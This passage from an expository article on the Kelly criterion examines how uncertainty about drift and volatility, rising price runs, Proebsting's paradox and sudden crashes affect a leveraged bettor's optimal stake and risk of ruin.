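A bettor with 30 years to go bets the same fraction of wealth as one who will stop tomorrow, if both have log utility and the same belief. For other utilities the horizon matters, because uncertainty about the drift is a risk that builds up over time.

Suppose a bettor keeps a stake f for τ years, and his current belief about the drift has mean μ̂ and variance V. His log wealth, measured against cash, has mean τ(fμ̂ − f²σ²/2) and variance f²σ²τ + f²Vτ². The first term of the variance comes from ordinary price fluctuations, which partly cancel over the years. The second comes from not knowing the drift and grows with the square of time, because an error in the estimated drift pushes wealth in the same direction every year.

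A log bettor cares only about the mean of log wealth, so neither part of the variance concerns him. A bettor whose utility is wealth^a/a maximises the mean plus a/2 times the variance. Setting the slope to zero gives

f = μ̂/((1 − a)σ² − aVτ).

When a is zero (log utility), the term with τ disappears. *Breaking the Dimensional Barrier* (2026) derives the formula in this way for a bettor who holds one stake until the end. *Learning and Portfolio Decisions for HARA Investors* (Longo and Mainini, 2015) gives the exact solution for a bettor who keeps revising his stake, and that solution can be rearranged into the same formula.

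The effect can be large. Suppose the bettor's belief about the drift has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5%, and volatility is the usual 16%. A cautious bettor with utility −1/wealth (a = −1) holds leverage of 0.98 if he is about to stop and 0.40 if he has 30 years left. A bettor who values wealth at its square root (a = 1/2) holds more leverage when he has longer left, 3.9 if he is about to stop and 7.6 with five years left. With 10.24 years or more left, he has no best stake, because he can raise his expected utility without limit by staking more. Compounded for that long at huge leverage, the gains from the small chance of a very high drift outweigh all other outcomes in his expected utility.

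That breakdown depends on the normal prior, which allows arbitrarily high drifts. *Extremal Behavior of Long-Term Investors with Power Utility* (Bäuerle and Grether, 2017) considers a bettor who believes that the drift is one of a finite list of positive values. As the horizon lengthens, a bettor with positive *a* stakes as if he were certain of the highest value on the list, and one with negative *a* as if he were certain of the lowest, however unlikely he thinks that value is. The log bettor keeps using the average.

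### What learning costs

By the last section's loss formula, an error in the drift lowers growth by the square of the error divided by 2σ². For a Bayesian bettor the average squared error is the variance of his belief, which after t years is cσ²/(σ² + ct). His average loss at that moment is therefore

c/(2(σ² + ct)) per year,

and adding this up from the start to year T gives

cost of learning = ½ ln(1 + cT/σ²).

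This is the average shortfall in log wealth compared with a bettor who knew the drift from the start. With a prior standard deviation of 5% and a volatility of 16%, the shortfall over 30 years is 0.68, so the learner's typical wealth (the exponential of his average log wealth) is about half that of the informed bettor.

Ten years of data carry about as much information as this prior, so a plug-in bettor with a fixed estimate from ten years of prices is a useful comparison. That bettor keeps losing an average of 5% a year. The Bayesian bettor loses 4.9% a year at first, but the annual loss falls to 2.5% after ten years and 1.2% after 30.

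| Years of betting | Bayesian bettor's typical wealth, as a share of the informed bettor's | Same for the fixed ten-year estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 61% |
| 30 | 50% | 22% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.7% |

The expected log wealth that the bettor loses by having to learn the drift also equals the Shannon information that T years of prices carry about it. *The Shannon information of filtrations and the additional logarithmic utility of insiders* studies this link between information and log wealth for investors who know more than others. Kelly had found a similar equality for a gambler with a private wire, whose best growth rate equals the rate at which the wire carries information.

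*Welfare effects of information and rationality in portfolio decisions under parameter uncertainty* (2017) extends the comparison to utilities other than log. Under these, a bettor can also lose by failing to plan for what he will learn later. The log bettor avoids this loss because planning ahead would not change his stake.

These costs are averages over all the drifts the prior allows, but the bettor faces only one. Pohlschmidt and Zhu (2026), in *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice*, compare an investor who learns from prices with one who keeps his first belief. They find that learning always helps on average over the prior but can hurt under a particular drift. If the first belief happens to be right, every revision moves the investor away from the correct position.

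Their investors have exponential utility, but a log bettor faces the same problem. For him, if the true drift is z prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the expected cost of learning is

½ ln(1 + cT/σ²) + (z² − 1)cT/(2(σ² + cT)).

A bettor who keeps his first stake, m/σ², loses z²cT/(2σ²) instead. The next table applies both formulas to the same 30 years.

| Distance of the true drift from the prior mean | Learner's typical wealth, as a share of the informed bettor's | Same for a bettor who keeps his first stake |
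|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 50% | 23% |
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 0.3% |

Learning does worse than keeping the first guess if the true drift is within 0.53 standard deviations of the prior mean. The bettor's prior gives this a probability of 41%. Over very short horizons the threshold rises to 0.71 standard deviations for both log and exponential utility, so learning is slightly more likely to hurt than to help. Learning is still worthwhile because it prevents enormous losses when the first guess was bad and causes moderate losses when it was good.

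A badly overconfident prior removes most of this protection. Suppose a bettor's prior for the drift has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 1%, but the true drift is 5%. The prior carries as much weight as 256 years of data, so after 30 years of returns averaging exactly 5%, he still estimates the drift at 9.5%. Although he follows Bayes' rule, he stakes nearly twice the Kelly fraction for all 30 years. His typical wealth grows to only 1.16 times what cash would have given him, compared with 4.3 times for the informed bettor.

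### A lower bound on wealth when prices move continuously

If the prior is centred on zero, a short derivation from the model gives an exact formula for the bettor's wealth. Wealth is measured relative to cash and starts at 1.

Imagine that the bettor divides his money among a large number of managers. Each manager keeps his own fixed leverage g for ever, and some have negative leverage, meaning that they bet against the asset. After T years, a manager with leverage g has turned each unit of money into

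exp(gX − g²σ²T/2).

The bettor divides the money among the managers according to his prior belief about the correct stake g, which is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance c/σ⁴. Managers whose leverage has earned more come to hold a larger share of the total. The expression above is also the likelihood ratio of the observed prices under a drift of gσ² versus a drift of zero, so each manager's share always equals the posterior probability that his leverage is correct. The leverage of the whole fund is therefore the posterior mean of g, which is the Bayesian bettor's stake. He and the fund always hold the same position and end with the same wealth.

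To find that wealth, we average the managers' results over the normal distribution. Completing the square in the exponent gives

wealth = (1 + cT/σ²)^(−1/2) × exp(cX²/(2σ²(σ² + cT))).

The same expression appears in Longo and Mainini as a step towards the optimal portfolio. Statisticians call this kind of averaging the method of mixtures, and *Pseudo-maximization and self-normalized processes* (2007) credits it to Robbins and Siegmund in 1970. Chiu (2024), in *Model-free portfolio allocation in continuous-time*, similarly averages the wealth of fixed mixes along a single price path, without assigning probabilities to paths.

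Since X² cannot be negative, the second factor is at least 1, so the bettor's wealth never falls below the first factor, however far the price drops. With a prior standard deviation of 5% and a volatility of 16%, he is sure to have at least 95% of what cash would have given him after one year, 71% after ten years and 50% after 30.

The Bayesian bettor's worst outcome is X = 0, which after 30 years means the price has fallen 32% against cash. He does better if the price falls further, because he spends much of the fall betting against the asset. If the price ends 90% down against cash, he has three times what he would have had by holding cash.

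This bound applies to falls from his starting wealth, and his drawdowns can be much larger. Suppose the price triples against cash in ten years, which takes his wealth to 3.0. If the price then drifts back down until X is zero at year 15, his wealth is 0.64. He has lost 79% from the peak, although the bound still holds and the price never moved suddenly.

If the prior mean isn't zero, the bound is lower. Au (2026), in *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection*, derives a limit on a likelihood ratio whose reciprocal is the log bettor's wealth. Turning that limit upside down gives

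wealth ≥ (1 + cT/σ²)^(−1/2) × exp(−m²/(2c)).

If the prior mean and standard deviation are both 5%, the guaranteed share after 30 years falls from 50% to 31%. For the overconfident bettor with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 1%, the extra factor is e^(−50), so the guarantee is worthless. A bettor who is certain of a non-zero drift has no positive lower bound, because no run of bad returns will make him reduce his leverage.

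The bound requires the price to move continuously, because a jump can leave one of the highly leveraged managers with negative wealth. The bettor must also know the volatility, trade constantly and without cost, and be free to borrow and sell short as much as the formula requires. Au states the last condition explicitly, along with constant volatility.

The stake is optimal, and the calculated cost of learning is correct, only if the drift is constant. But the bound holds even if the drift changes, because the formula for wealth contains only X, T, σ and the prior's variance. *Expert Opinions and Logarithmic Utility Maximization for Multivariate Stock Returns* (2016) covers a drift that changes over time. A log bettor then still bases his stake on the mean of his current belief, but he needs an updating rule that gives less weight to old data.

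### When the bettor's volatility is too low

Whatever stakes a bettor holds, his log wealth is the sum of his stakes times the asset's returns, minus a drag of ½∫f²σ²dt, where σ is the true volatility. If he believes that the volatility is s, he expects a drag of only ½∫f²s²dt. On the same positions and the same returns, he therefore ends with less log wealth than he expected, by

extra loss = ½∫f²(σ² − s²)dt.

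Suppose the true volatility is 16% but the bettor believes it is 12%. The extra loss is 2.2% a year at leverage of 2 and 9% a year at leverage of 4.

He will also tend to have more leverage, because s appears in the formula for his stake. In the earlier example, where the price tripled against cash in ten years, a bettor with a prior centred on zero would reach leverage of 2.4 if he used the right volatility and 5.4 if he believed it was 12%. At 5.4, the extra loss is 16% a year.

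Repeating the derivation with s in the stake and σ in the market gives his wealth as a product of three factors:

(1 + cT/s²)^(−σ²/(2s²)) × exp(cX²/(2s²(s² + cT))) × exp(−½∫f²(σ² − s²)dt).

For s = 12% and 30 years, the first factor is 20%, down from 50% for a bettor who knows the volatility. When s is too low, the third factor can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the bound no longer holds. This factor depends on every stake the Bayesian bettor held along the way, so he can lose almost everything if the price rises a long way and comes back, even though X ends at zero and the price never jumps.

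Overestimating the volatility is much safer. The third factor is then at least 1, so the first factor is again a lower bound. If he believes that the volatility is 20%, he is sure to have at least 71% of what cash would have given him after 30 years, compared with 50% if he uses the correct figure, but his wealth grows more slowly on average.

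## How a rising run inflates the stake

A bettor stakes too much if he underestimates the volatility or overestimates the drift. A long, calm rise in prices leads him to do both. It also makes him richer, so he applies the inflated fraction to a larger sum, and his position is largest when the rise ends.

### From gains to leverage

When a bettor estimates drift and volatility from recent prices, each good month raises the average return in his record, and so his estimate of the drift. If the daily moves are small, his estimate of the volatility also falls. Both changes raise his stake, and they tend to occur together because share prices mostly rise in quiet markets and fall in turbulent ones. Lv and Meister (2009), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes*, suggest that falling volatility could feed a bubble if many investors responded to it by borrowing more.

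A bettor's profits also enlarge his position. A Kelly bettor who knows the odds bets more money after a win and less after a loss. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations, Zeno's Paradox, and the Spectacular Financial Crisis* (2018) contrasts this with a type of credit investment whose managers bet more after losses to win back the shortfall. Knowing the odds protects the Kelly bettor from one danger, because his fraction stays fixed as his wealth grows. If he has to estimate the odds, a rising run increases both his fraction and his wealth, and his position grows in proportion to their product.

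### Two good years

Suppose an asset has a true excess drift of 5% and a volatility of 20%, so the Kelly fraction is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. Then come two years in which the excess return averages 20% a year and the measured volatility is only 10%. A plug-in bettor who uses just those two years stakes

0.20/0.10² = 20.

That is 16 times the Kelly fraction. His drift estimate is four times too high, and his variance estimate is four times too low. Either error alone would have raised the stake to 5.

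The stake climbs at an uneven pace. The next table shows this for a bettor who always uses the latest two years of prices, and whose record before the run happened to match the true values exactly.

| Months into the run | Estimated drift | Estimated volatility | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 8.8% | 18.0% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 12.5% | 15.8% | 5.0 |
| 18 | 16.3% | 13.2% | 9.3 |
| 24 | 20% | 10% | 20 |

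More than half of the increase in the stake comes in the last six months. Each half-year of calm lowers the variance estimate by the same amount, but that amount is a larger share of what remains each time.

A measured volatility of 10% means the market must really have been calmer for those two years. If the true figure had been 20% throughout, he would almost certainly have measured between 18% and 22% from two years of daily prices. The 20% is then the level volatility later returns to, and the right stake during the calm depends on what happened to the drift. If the drift stayed at 5%, the Kelly fraction was temporarily 5. If it shrank in proportion to the variance, as in the first of Merton's three models, the Kelly fraction was 1.25 all along, so a stake of 20 is far too high either way.

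Luck can explain a rising run's high return, but not its low volatility. An asset with an annual drift of 5% and a volatility of 10% averages 20% or more a year over two years about one time in 60, so an investor who watches several hundred such assets will usually find a few that do.

Suppose a Bayesian bettor sees the same two years of returns, and his prior for the drift has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5%. By the posterior-mean formula, he stakes 1.67 if he sets the volatility at 20% and 10 if he sets it at 10%. With the lower volatility, his drift estimate rises from 6.7% to 10%, and he divides it by a variance a quarter as large. The estimate rises because he treats less noisy returns as more informative, so his prior carries as much weight as only four years of data, compared with 16 years at 20% volatility. A sensible prior for the drift therefore protects him much less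 if he sets the volatility too low.

A prior for volatility would not help him much if he assumed that volatility was constant, because about 500 daily returns would outweigh almost any prior and make him confident that volatility was 10%. He needs a model in which volatility can change, so that two calm years don't rule out a return to 20%.

The money at risk grows faster than the leverage. Suppose both versions of the Bayesian bettor start with 100, use their chosen volatility from the first day, and see the price rise steadily. By the end of the two years, the price is up 48% against cash.

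| | Volatility set at 20% | Volatility set at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Stake at the start | 1.25 | 5 |
| Position at the start | 125 | 500 |
| Wealth after one year | 129 | 269 |
| Position after one year | 190 | 2,150 |
| Wealth after two years | 173 | 995 |
| Stake after two years | 1.67 | 10 |
| Position after two years | 289 | 9,950 |

The second bettor's position has grown 20-fold because his wealth rose tenfold and his leverage doubled. A 1% fall in the price would have cost him 5 at the start, but at the end it costs him about 100, as much as he began with. The same fall costs the first bettor less than 3.

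If the calm continues and the drift is 5%, a stake of 10 is twice the Kelly fraction, so his log growth rate is zero. If volatility returns to 20%, his log growth rate at that stake is −150% a year, which would leave him with about a fifth of his wealth after a year.

He would of course revise his estimates as the market changed, but a two-year window reacts slowly. Suppose the plug-in bettor from the earlier table reaches a stake of 20, and from then on the asset behaves normally, with a drift of 5% and a volatility of 20%. Three months later, his window still contains 21 months of the run. He measures a volatility of 11.7% and a drift of 18%, and his stake is still 13. By then he has typically lost about two thirds of his wealth, even if the price never jumped and its average return was exactly what it should have been. (A jump could do the same in a day: at leverage of 20, a 5% fall takes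 everything.)

### The same run through different estimators

The change in the stake depends mostly on how much weight the bettor gives the last two years. In the next table, 20 ordinary years come before the run, with an average excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. Exponential weighting gives older returns less weight, and the half-life is the age at which a return counts half as much as a new one. Bettors who use exponential weighting start from estimates of 5% and 20%. The last column gives the log growth rate above interest if the asset goes back to normal and the bettor keeps his new stake. The best possible rate is 3.1%.

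| Estimator | Drift | Volatility | Stake after the run | Yearly growth at that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian prior, volatility set at 20% | 6.7% | 20% | 1.67 | 2.8% |
| Whole history (22 years) | 6.4% | 19.3% | 1.71 | 2.7% |
| Ten-year window | 8.0% | 18.4% | 2.35 | 0.7% |
| Exponential weights, half-life five years | 8.6% | 18.1% | 2.64 | −0.7% |
| Five-year window | 11.0% | 16.7% | 3.93 | −11% |
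| Exponential weights, half-life two years | 12.5% | 15.8% | 5.0 | −25% |
| Whole history for drift, recent months for volatility | 6.4% | 10% | 6.4 | −49% |
| Bayesian prior, volatility set at 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 | −150% |
| Two-year window | 20% | 10% | 20 | −700% |

The whole-history bettor and the first Bayesian end up with nearly the same stake, since the prior counts for 16 years of data and the earlier record for 20. The bettor who takes his drift from the whole history and his volatility from recent months ends up with more than five times the Kelly fraction. His method looks sensible, since drift takes a long record to estimate and volatility changes over time. But even if he knew that the drift was 5%, dividing it by the latest variance would give him a stake of 5. That may be right while the calm lasts, but he has to cut it to 1.25 as soon as the calm ends, and each month's delay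 costs him about 2.3% in growth.

Long records have a drawback too, because a mistake stays in them longer. The ten-year bettor keeps a stake of about 2.35 for eight more ordinary years, until the run starts to leave his window, and loses 2.4% of growth a year. The five-year bettor keeps his stake of 3.93 for only three more years, but loses 14% a year. The ten-year bettor still loses less in total, because his error is smaller and the yearly loss grows with the square of the error.

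Two years of returns at a volatility of 20% give a standard error of 14 percentage points for the drift, and even a volatility of 10% gives 7 points. A short record would be better if the drift had really risen to 20%, but a bettor who relies on the two-year window is treating weak evidence of a change as proof.

Peters and Adamou made a similar comparison with real prices. For each day in their record of the S&P 500, they calculated the constant leverage that would have earned the most since August 1955, then repeated this for windows of 5 to 40 years. The best leverage varied widely in the short windows. Measured from 1955, it moved towards 1 over the decades and was 1.17 in March 2017, before trading costs. They also found a run of 14 trading days in the spring of 1971 on which the index beat interest every day, so within that run higher leverage would always have earned more.

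Peters and Adamou argue that markets pull the best leverage towards 1, and they count the 1.17 as strong support. With 62 years of data, its standard error is about 0.8, so a true value of 2 would fit almost as well. Their results are better evidence for the size of the sampling error, because over windows from weeks to decades the best leverage varied about as much as the formula 1/(σ√T) predicts, and slightly more in the shortest windows.

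The choice of window matters for other assets too. *Asymptotic Invariance of Kelly Allocation Under Power-Law Asset Dynamics* (2026) gives a Kelly fraction of about 0.74 for Bitcoin, with variance measured over four-year windows, and warns that the figure depends on the window, the period of price history used and how the data are treated.

It is less clear whether an up-to-date volatility estimate is worth having. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) used a trading test to compare several volatility estimates in the Kelly formula at matched leverage. An estimate based on data from before 2016 and held fixed for six years produced a growth rate of 26.7%, against 24.8% for a standard deviation that followed the latest data. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.3 to +9.5 percentage points, so the fixed estimate may have been better or worse. Because leverage was nearly the same in both cases,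 the test also leaves out the main risk of the moving estimate, that it raises leverage after a calm spell.

### Why a Bayesian does not expect his stake to rise

A rising run increases a Bayesian bettor's stake, but if he knows the volatility, he does not expect the stake to rise over time. His best guess of his future estimate of the drift is always his present estimate, because if he expected it to be higher next month, he would already have a reason to raise it. Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. With known volatility, his stake is the estimate divided by a constant, so it is a martingale too.

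With the prior above and a known volatility of 20%, he starts with a stake of 1.25 times his wealth. He expects the stake to be the same in two years, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If returns average 20% a year, which is one standard deviation better than he expected, the stake rises to 1.67. At the start, he thought an average of −10% a year or worse was just as likely as 20% or better, and that would have lowered the stake to 0.83 or below.

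After the good run he doesn't believe that he is overbetting, and on average he is right. If thousands of assets had drifts spread out as his prior describes, those that had just returned 20% a year for two years would include some with high drifts and others that were lucky. Their average drift would be 6.7%, which is exactly his estimate. A plug-in bettor who also knows that volatility is 20% would stake 5 on each of them. His average growth would then be −17% a year, because he treats the whole return as drift, including the part that was luck.

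The asset in our example belongs to the lucky group, since its drift is only 5%. So the Bayesian's stake of 1.67 is a third too high, which costs him about 0.35% a year. Someone who knew the true drift would expect the stake to fall back slowly, to 1.52 after ten more years of average returns. The Bayesian expects no decline, because he can't tell from the prices which group his asset is in.

These errors can build up for a long time. If the true drift equals the bettor's prior mean, luck moves his stake furthest from the right value after 16 years, when the data have as much weight as the prior. At that point, about 1 in 44 such bettors will be staking more than twice the Kelly fraction, even though they started with the right stake and followed Bayes' rule throughout.

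The argument fails if he estimates volatility from a short record and treats the result as exact. Suppose volatility is constant and he measures the variance over the latest 21 trading days. His variance estimates are right on average, but he divides by them, so an underestimate raises his stake by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. His average stake is about 11% too high. With two years of data, the same bias is only 0.4%. The argument also fails if he treats a calm spell as permanent, because during one he should expect his volatility estimate to rise and his stake to fall.

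### Proebsting's paradox

In all these cases the stake rose because the bettor's estimates changed. The computer scientist Todd Proebsting found a case in which a Kelly bettor's stake grows past what looks like the proper limit even though the bettor's beliefs never change. He emailed it to Thorp, who published it in 2008.

A bettor with 100 gives an event an even chance. A bookmaker offers odds of 2 to 1, so the bettor stakes 25% of his wealth. Before the event is decided, the bookmaker raises the odds on new bets to 5 to 1. The first bet would leave the bettor with 75 if he loses and 150 if he wins. An extra stake of x changes these to 75 − x and 150 + 5x. The average of their logarithms is highest at x = 22.5, which brings his total stake to 47.5. He would have staked only 40 if the odds had been 5 to 1 from the start, so he bets more when part of the bet is at worse odds.

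The financial writer Aaron Brown explained this to Thorp by pricing the first bet at the new odds. That bet wins 50 or loses 25. A stake of 12.5 at 5 to 1 wins 62.5 or loses 12.5, which is 12.5 better either way. The improvement in the odds has therefore cost the bettor 12.5, just as a fall in price costs someone who has already bought. He has 87.5 left, and the Kelly stake at 5 to 1 is 40% of that, or 35. His first bet already counts as 12.5 of this, so he adds 22.5. His two stakes total 47.5, of which 35 is at risk and 12.5 is already lost.

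Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, agrees but thinks the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out why a loss doesn't make the bettor stake less. A log bettor who becomes poorer reduces his reserve as well as the winnings he hopes for. With 100, he would have kept 60 out of the bet at 5 to 1. With 87.5, he keeps 52.5, and everything else has gone to the bookmaker.

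Thorp noticed that the bookmaker can keep raising the odds. Suppose they start at 2 to 1 and double each time, to 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, and so on. At each step the bettor stakes a quarter of what he would have left if he lost the bets he has already placed.

| Odds | Added stake | Total staked | Wealth if he loses | Wealth if he wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 150 |
| 4 to 1 | 18.8 | 43.8 | 56 | 225 |
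| 8 to 1 | 14.1 | 57.8 | 42 | 338 |
| 16 to 1 | 10.5 | 68.4 | 32 | 506 |
| 1,024 to 1 (tenth offer) | 1.9 | 94.4 | 5.6 | 5,767 |

A Kelly bettor never stakes as much as half his wealth on a single bet with an even chance of winning, however good the odds. Here he has staked 94% of it by the tenth offer and has an even chance of losing that stake. He never stakes everything, so a loss wouldn't strictly bankrupt him, but enough offers will bring the unstaked remainder arbitrarily close to zero.

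A bettor who had waited for the tenth offer would have staked 50 and ended with either 50 or about 51,250. Either amount is nearly nine times what the man on the ladder has after the same result.

On Thorp's ladder, the bettor's expected log wealth rises with each offer. A bookmaker can eliminate that gain by raising the odds in tiny steps. If the odds climb smoothly from evens, the bettor is always just willing to add a little more, and by the time they reach b to 1 he has staked a fraction 1 − 1/√b of his wealth. At 4 to 1 he has staked half, and at 100 to 1 he has staked 90%. He then has an even chance of ending with ten times his starting wealth or a tenth of it, so his expected log wealth is the same as before he started. Zambrano proves that, for any fraction less than one, a bookmaker can design a schedule of odds that leads a Kelly bettor to stake that fraction of his wealth with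 almost no expected growth.

### Replies to the paradox

One could object that the bettor should have anticipated the better odds. The Kelly calculation for the first bet treats it as the last one he will be offered. Suppose instead that he knows there is a 25% chance of a later offer at 5 to 1. To maximise expected log wealth over both bets, he stakes 15% of his bankroll at 2 to 1 instead of 25%. If the chance of the later offer is 50%, he stakes nothing and waits.

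This deals with Proebsting's own example, but not with every version. In Zambrano's, the bettor sees the whole schedule before he bets, but he can get the good odds only by first staking money at the poor ones. Because he can't simply wait for the good odds, knowing they are coming doesn't protect him, and he still stakes 90%.

Zambrano shows that any risk-averse bettor who maximises expected utility has this weakness, not only the Kelly bettor. A half Kelly bettor stakes 12.5% of his wealth at 2 to 1 and then another 12.5% at 5 to 1, for a total of 25%. He would have staked only 20% if he had been offered 5 to 1 alone. With more generous odds, a bookmaker can get nearly all of his wealth too.

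A better defence is for the bettor to doubt his own probability. Someone who offers 100 to 1 on an event the bettor thinks has an even chance is either foolish or better informed, and the bettor should consider the second possibility. Odds of b to 1 imply a probability of 1/(1 + b), and half Kelly staking is equivalent to full Kelly staking on the ordinary average of that probability and the bettor's own. But if his own probability is 50%, the average never falls below 25%, so sufficiently long odds still look very favourable.

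Zambrano's example of a safer rule instead takes the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which falls towards zero as the odds lengthen. By this rule, the bettor stakes 11% of his wealth on a single offer of 2 to 1, 15% at 5 to 1 and only 6% at 100 to 1. He never risks more than 19.2% on the event, whatever the schedule of odds. The example shows how quickly his confidence has to fall for the ladder to stop working. Zambrano doesn't defend the rule as a correct way to form beliefs, and it wastes good bets if the bettor knows the probability.

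### When the bettor can sell

Much of the paradox disappears for an asset that trades. The bet is like a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens. The ticket costs 33.3 at 2 to 1 and 16.7 at 5 to 1, so the improvement in the odds halves the price. After buying more, the bettor holds tickets worth 35 and has total wealth of 87.5. His position is therefore 40% of his wealth, which is the Kelly fraction at current prices. He gets 47.5% only if he divides what he paid by his earlier wealth, which an investor who values his holdings at market prices every day never does.

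The bettor still takes losses on Thorp's ladder. The ticket's price falls from 33.3 to about 0.1, and by the tenth offer his wealth at market prices is down 89%, before anyone knows whether the event will happen. Half of what he has left is in tickets. He kept buying as the price fell because he never doubted that they were worth 50.

An investor who is sure of an asset's proper price does the same. Lv and Meister work out the Kelly fraction for an asset whose price tends to return to a fixed level, so that its drift is high when the price is low. With the figures from their simulation, the bettor begins with leverage of 1.4. If the price falls by 10%, he raises it to 3.6, and if the price rises by 10%, he sells everything and goes short by about half his wealth. These stakes are right if the asset really behaves this way. But if the level has shifted without his noticing, each fall looks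 like a better bargain, and he keeps raising his leverage as he loses.

The bettor in the rising run buys more after the price goes up because he reads too much into the rise. The man on the ladder makes the opposite mistake, buying more after a fall because he reads nothing into it. If the asset's drift and volatility were constant and known, neither would change his leverage. Either can get out by selling, but he will want to buy as long as he trusts his estimate.

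## Why a sudden fall bankrupts a leveraged bettor

A bettor can get out of an oversized position only if he has time to sell before the price falls too far. When the price jumps (changes too suddenly for him to trade during the move), he holds his whole position through the fall.

Suppose he holds f times his own wealth in the asset, and the price changes by a return R, measured above interest, before he can trade. He gains or loses fR for each unit of his wealth, so the move multiplies his wealth by

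1 + fR.

This is zero when R = −1/f. A sudden fall of 1/f or more therefore bankrupts him.

The last section's plug-in bettor reached leverage of 20 after two good years. With 100 of his own money, he borrows 1,900 and holds 2,000 of the asset. If the price drops by 5%, the asset is worth 1,900, which is just enough to repay the loan. If it drops by 6%, he owes 20 more than he has. The Bayesian bettor who set the volatility at 10% had leverage of 10, so a 10% fall bankrupts him. The one who set it at 20% had leverage of 1.67, so he survives any fall smaller than 60%.

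A slow slide does much less damage than a sudden fall of the same size, because the bettor sells on the way down. At leverage of 20, a 1% fall costs him 20 of his 100. He then sells enough to bring his position back to 20 times the remaining 80, so the next 1% fall costs him only 16. After five such falls the price is down 4.9% and he still has 33. If he trades continuously to keep his leverage at f during a perfectly smooth slide, a total fall of d leaves him with (1 − d)^f of his wealth.

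| Leverage | Sudden fall that takes everything | Wealth left after a smooth slide of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 1.67 | 60% | 22% |

At leverage below 1, a share would have to fall by more than 100% to bankrupt the bettor, which is impossible. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, note that holding any cash rules out ruin for gamblers who don't borrow. A sudden rise can bankrupt a bettor who has sold the asset short. If he is short by twice his wealth, a 50% rise bankrupts him.

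### Trading at intervals

The bettor can't change his position between trades, so even an ordinary price move can have the same effect as a jump. The usual model for prices at set dates keeps the continuous price model but lets the bettor trade only once a day, week or month. The log return over each interval is then normally distributed and has no lower bound, so the price can fall by any amount short of 100% before he next trades. Any leverage above 1 therefore carries some chance of bankruptcy.

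At high leverage this chance can be large. The next table gives a bettor's chance of going bankrupt within a year if he restores his leverage at each trading date and the asset has an excess drift of 5% and a volatility of 20%.

| Leverage | Trading daily | Trading weekly | Trading monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10^14 | 0.3% | 31% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 80% | 90% |

At moderate leverage the chance of bankruptcy is tiny, but a strict log maximiser still refuses to take it. The log of zero is minus infinity, and he counts debt as no better than having nothing, so any stake with a chance of bankruptcy gives him an expected log wealth of minus infinity, however good the other outcomes are. Temme (2011), in *Power Utility Maximization in Exponential Lévy Models*, shows that a log bettor who trades at set dates can stake only between 0 and 100% of his wealth. If the best stake with continuous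 trading is above 100%, the best stake with periodic trading is exactly 100%, however short the intervals. *Portfolio optimization under dynamic risk constraints* (2016) likewise excludes borrowing and short selling for an investor who trades at set dates.

We can check this from the slope of expected log wealth at a stake of 1. Over an interval of h years, the slope is

1 − E[1/(1 + R)] = 1 − e^(−(μ − σ²)h),

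which is positive whenever μ is greater than σ², that is, whenever μ/σ² is above 1. The bettor would gain by staking slightly more if wealth could not reach zero. But expected log wealth drops to minus infinity as soon as he borrows anything, so he stops at 1.

For the asset with μ = 5% and σ = 16%, μ/σ² is 1.95. A bettor who trades monthly at that leverage goes bankrupt if the price falls by 51% in a month. Under the normal model, the probability of such a fall is about 1 in 10^54. To avoid it, the strict log maximiser cuts his leverage to 1, which reduces his growth from 4.9% to 3.7% a year.

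That is a large sacrifice to avoid something that will never happen if the model is right. *On asymptotic optimality of Merton's myopic portfolio strategies for discrete time market* (Rodkina and Dokuchaev, 2014) avoids the problem by attaching a finite penalty to each unit of debt. It studies power utilities, such as the square root of wealth, not log utility. However large the finite penalty is, the continuous-time stake comes close to the best one as the trading interval shrinks. In the paper's numerical experiments, trading once a week was often enough, and with daily trading the error was almost negligible. Dokuchaev had found earlier that the gap never closes if negative wealth has a utility of minus infinity.

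For a bettor with modest leverage, then, trading at intervals is a minor problem as long as prices follow the model. In *The relaxed investor and parameter uncertainty*, Rogers (2001) found that uncertainty about the parameters typically has a bigger effect than reviewing the portfolio infrequently. But the probability that the normal model is wrong about large falls is far greater than 1 in 10^54. In *Awareness of crash risk improves Kelly strategies in simulated financial time series*, Gerlach, Kreuser and Sornette (2020) argue that Kelly bettors who assume normal returns take on too much leverage and fail to anticipate crashes.

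### The best stake when the price can jump

To allow for crashes, we can add jumps to the continuous model. Let μ now be the excess drift between jumps and σ the volatility between them. Jumps arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each has a return J, which is negative for a crash. A jump multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + fJ, so his growth rate above interest is

fμ − f²σ²/2 + λE[log(1 + fJ)].

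The best stake is where the slope of this expression is zero:

μ − fσ² + λE[J/(1 + fJ)] = 0.

Suppose the drift between jumps is 7%, the volatility is 12%, and the price drops by 25% about once every ten years (λ = 0.1). The equation becomes

0.07 − 0.0144f − 0.025/(1 − 0.25f) = 0,

and its solution is f = 1.76. At that stake a crash costs the bettor 44% of his wealth, and his long-run growth is 4.3% a year above interest.

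Without the crash term, the same drift and volatility give a stake of 0.07/0.0144 = 4.86 times wealth. A 25% fall wipes out a bettor with leverage of 4 or more, so a bettor who stakes 4.86 times wealth goes bankrupt at the first crash.

Putting the true overall mean and variance into the ordinary Kelly formula also gives too high a stake. Crashes lower the average excess return to 4.5% a year and raise the variance to 0.0207, which gives a stake of 2.18. This is too high because the formula treats variance from crashes like variance from small daily moves, although one large loss reduces log wealth by more than many small moves with the same total variance.

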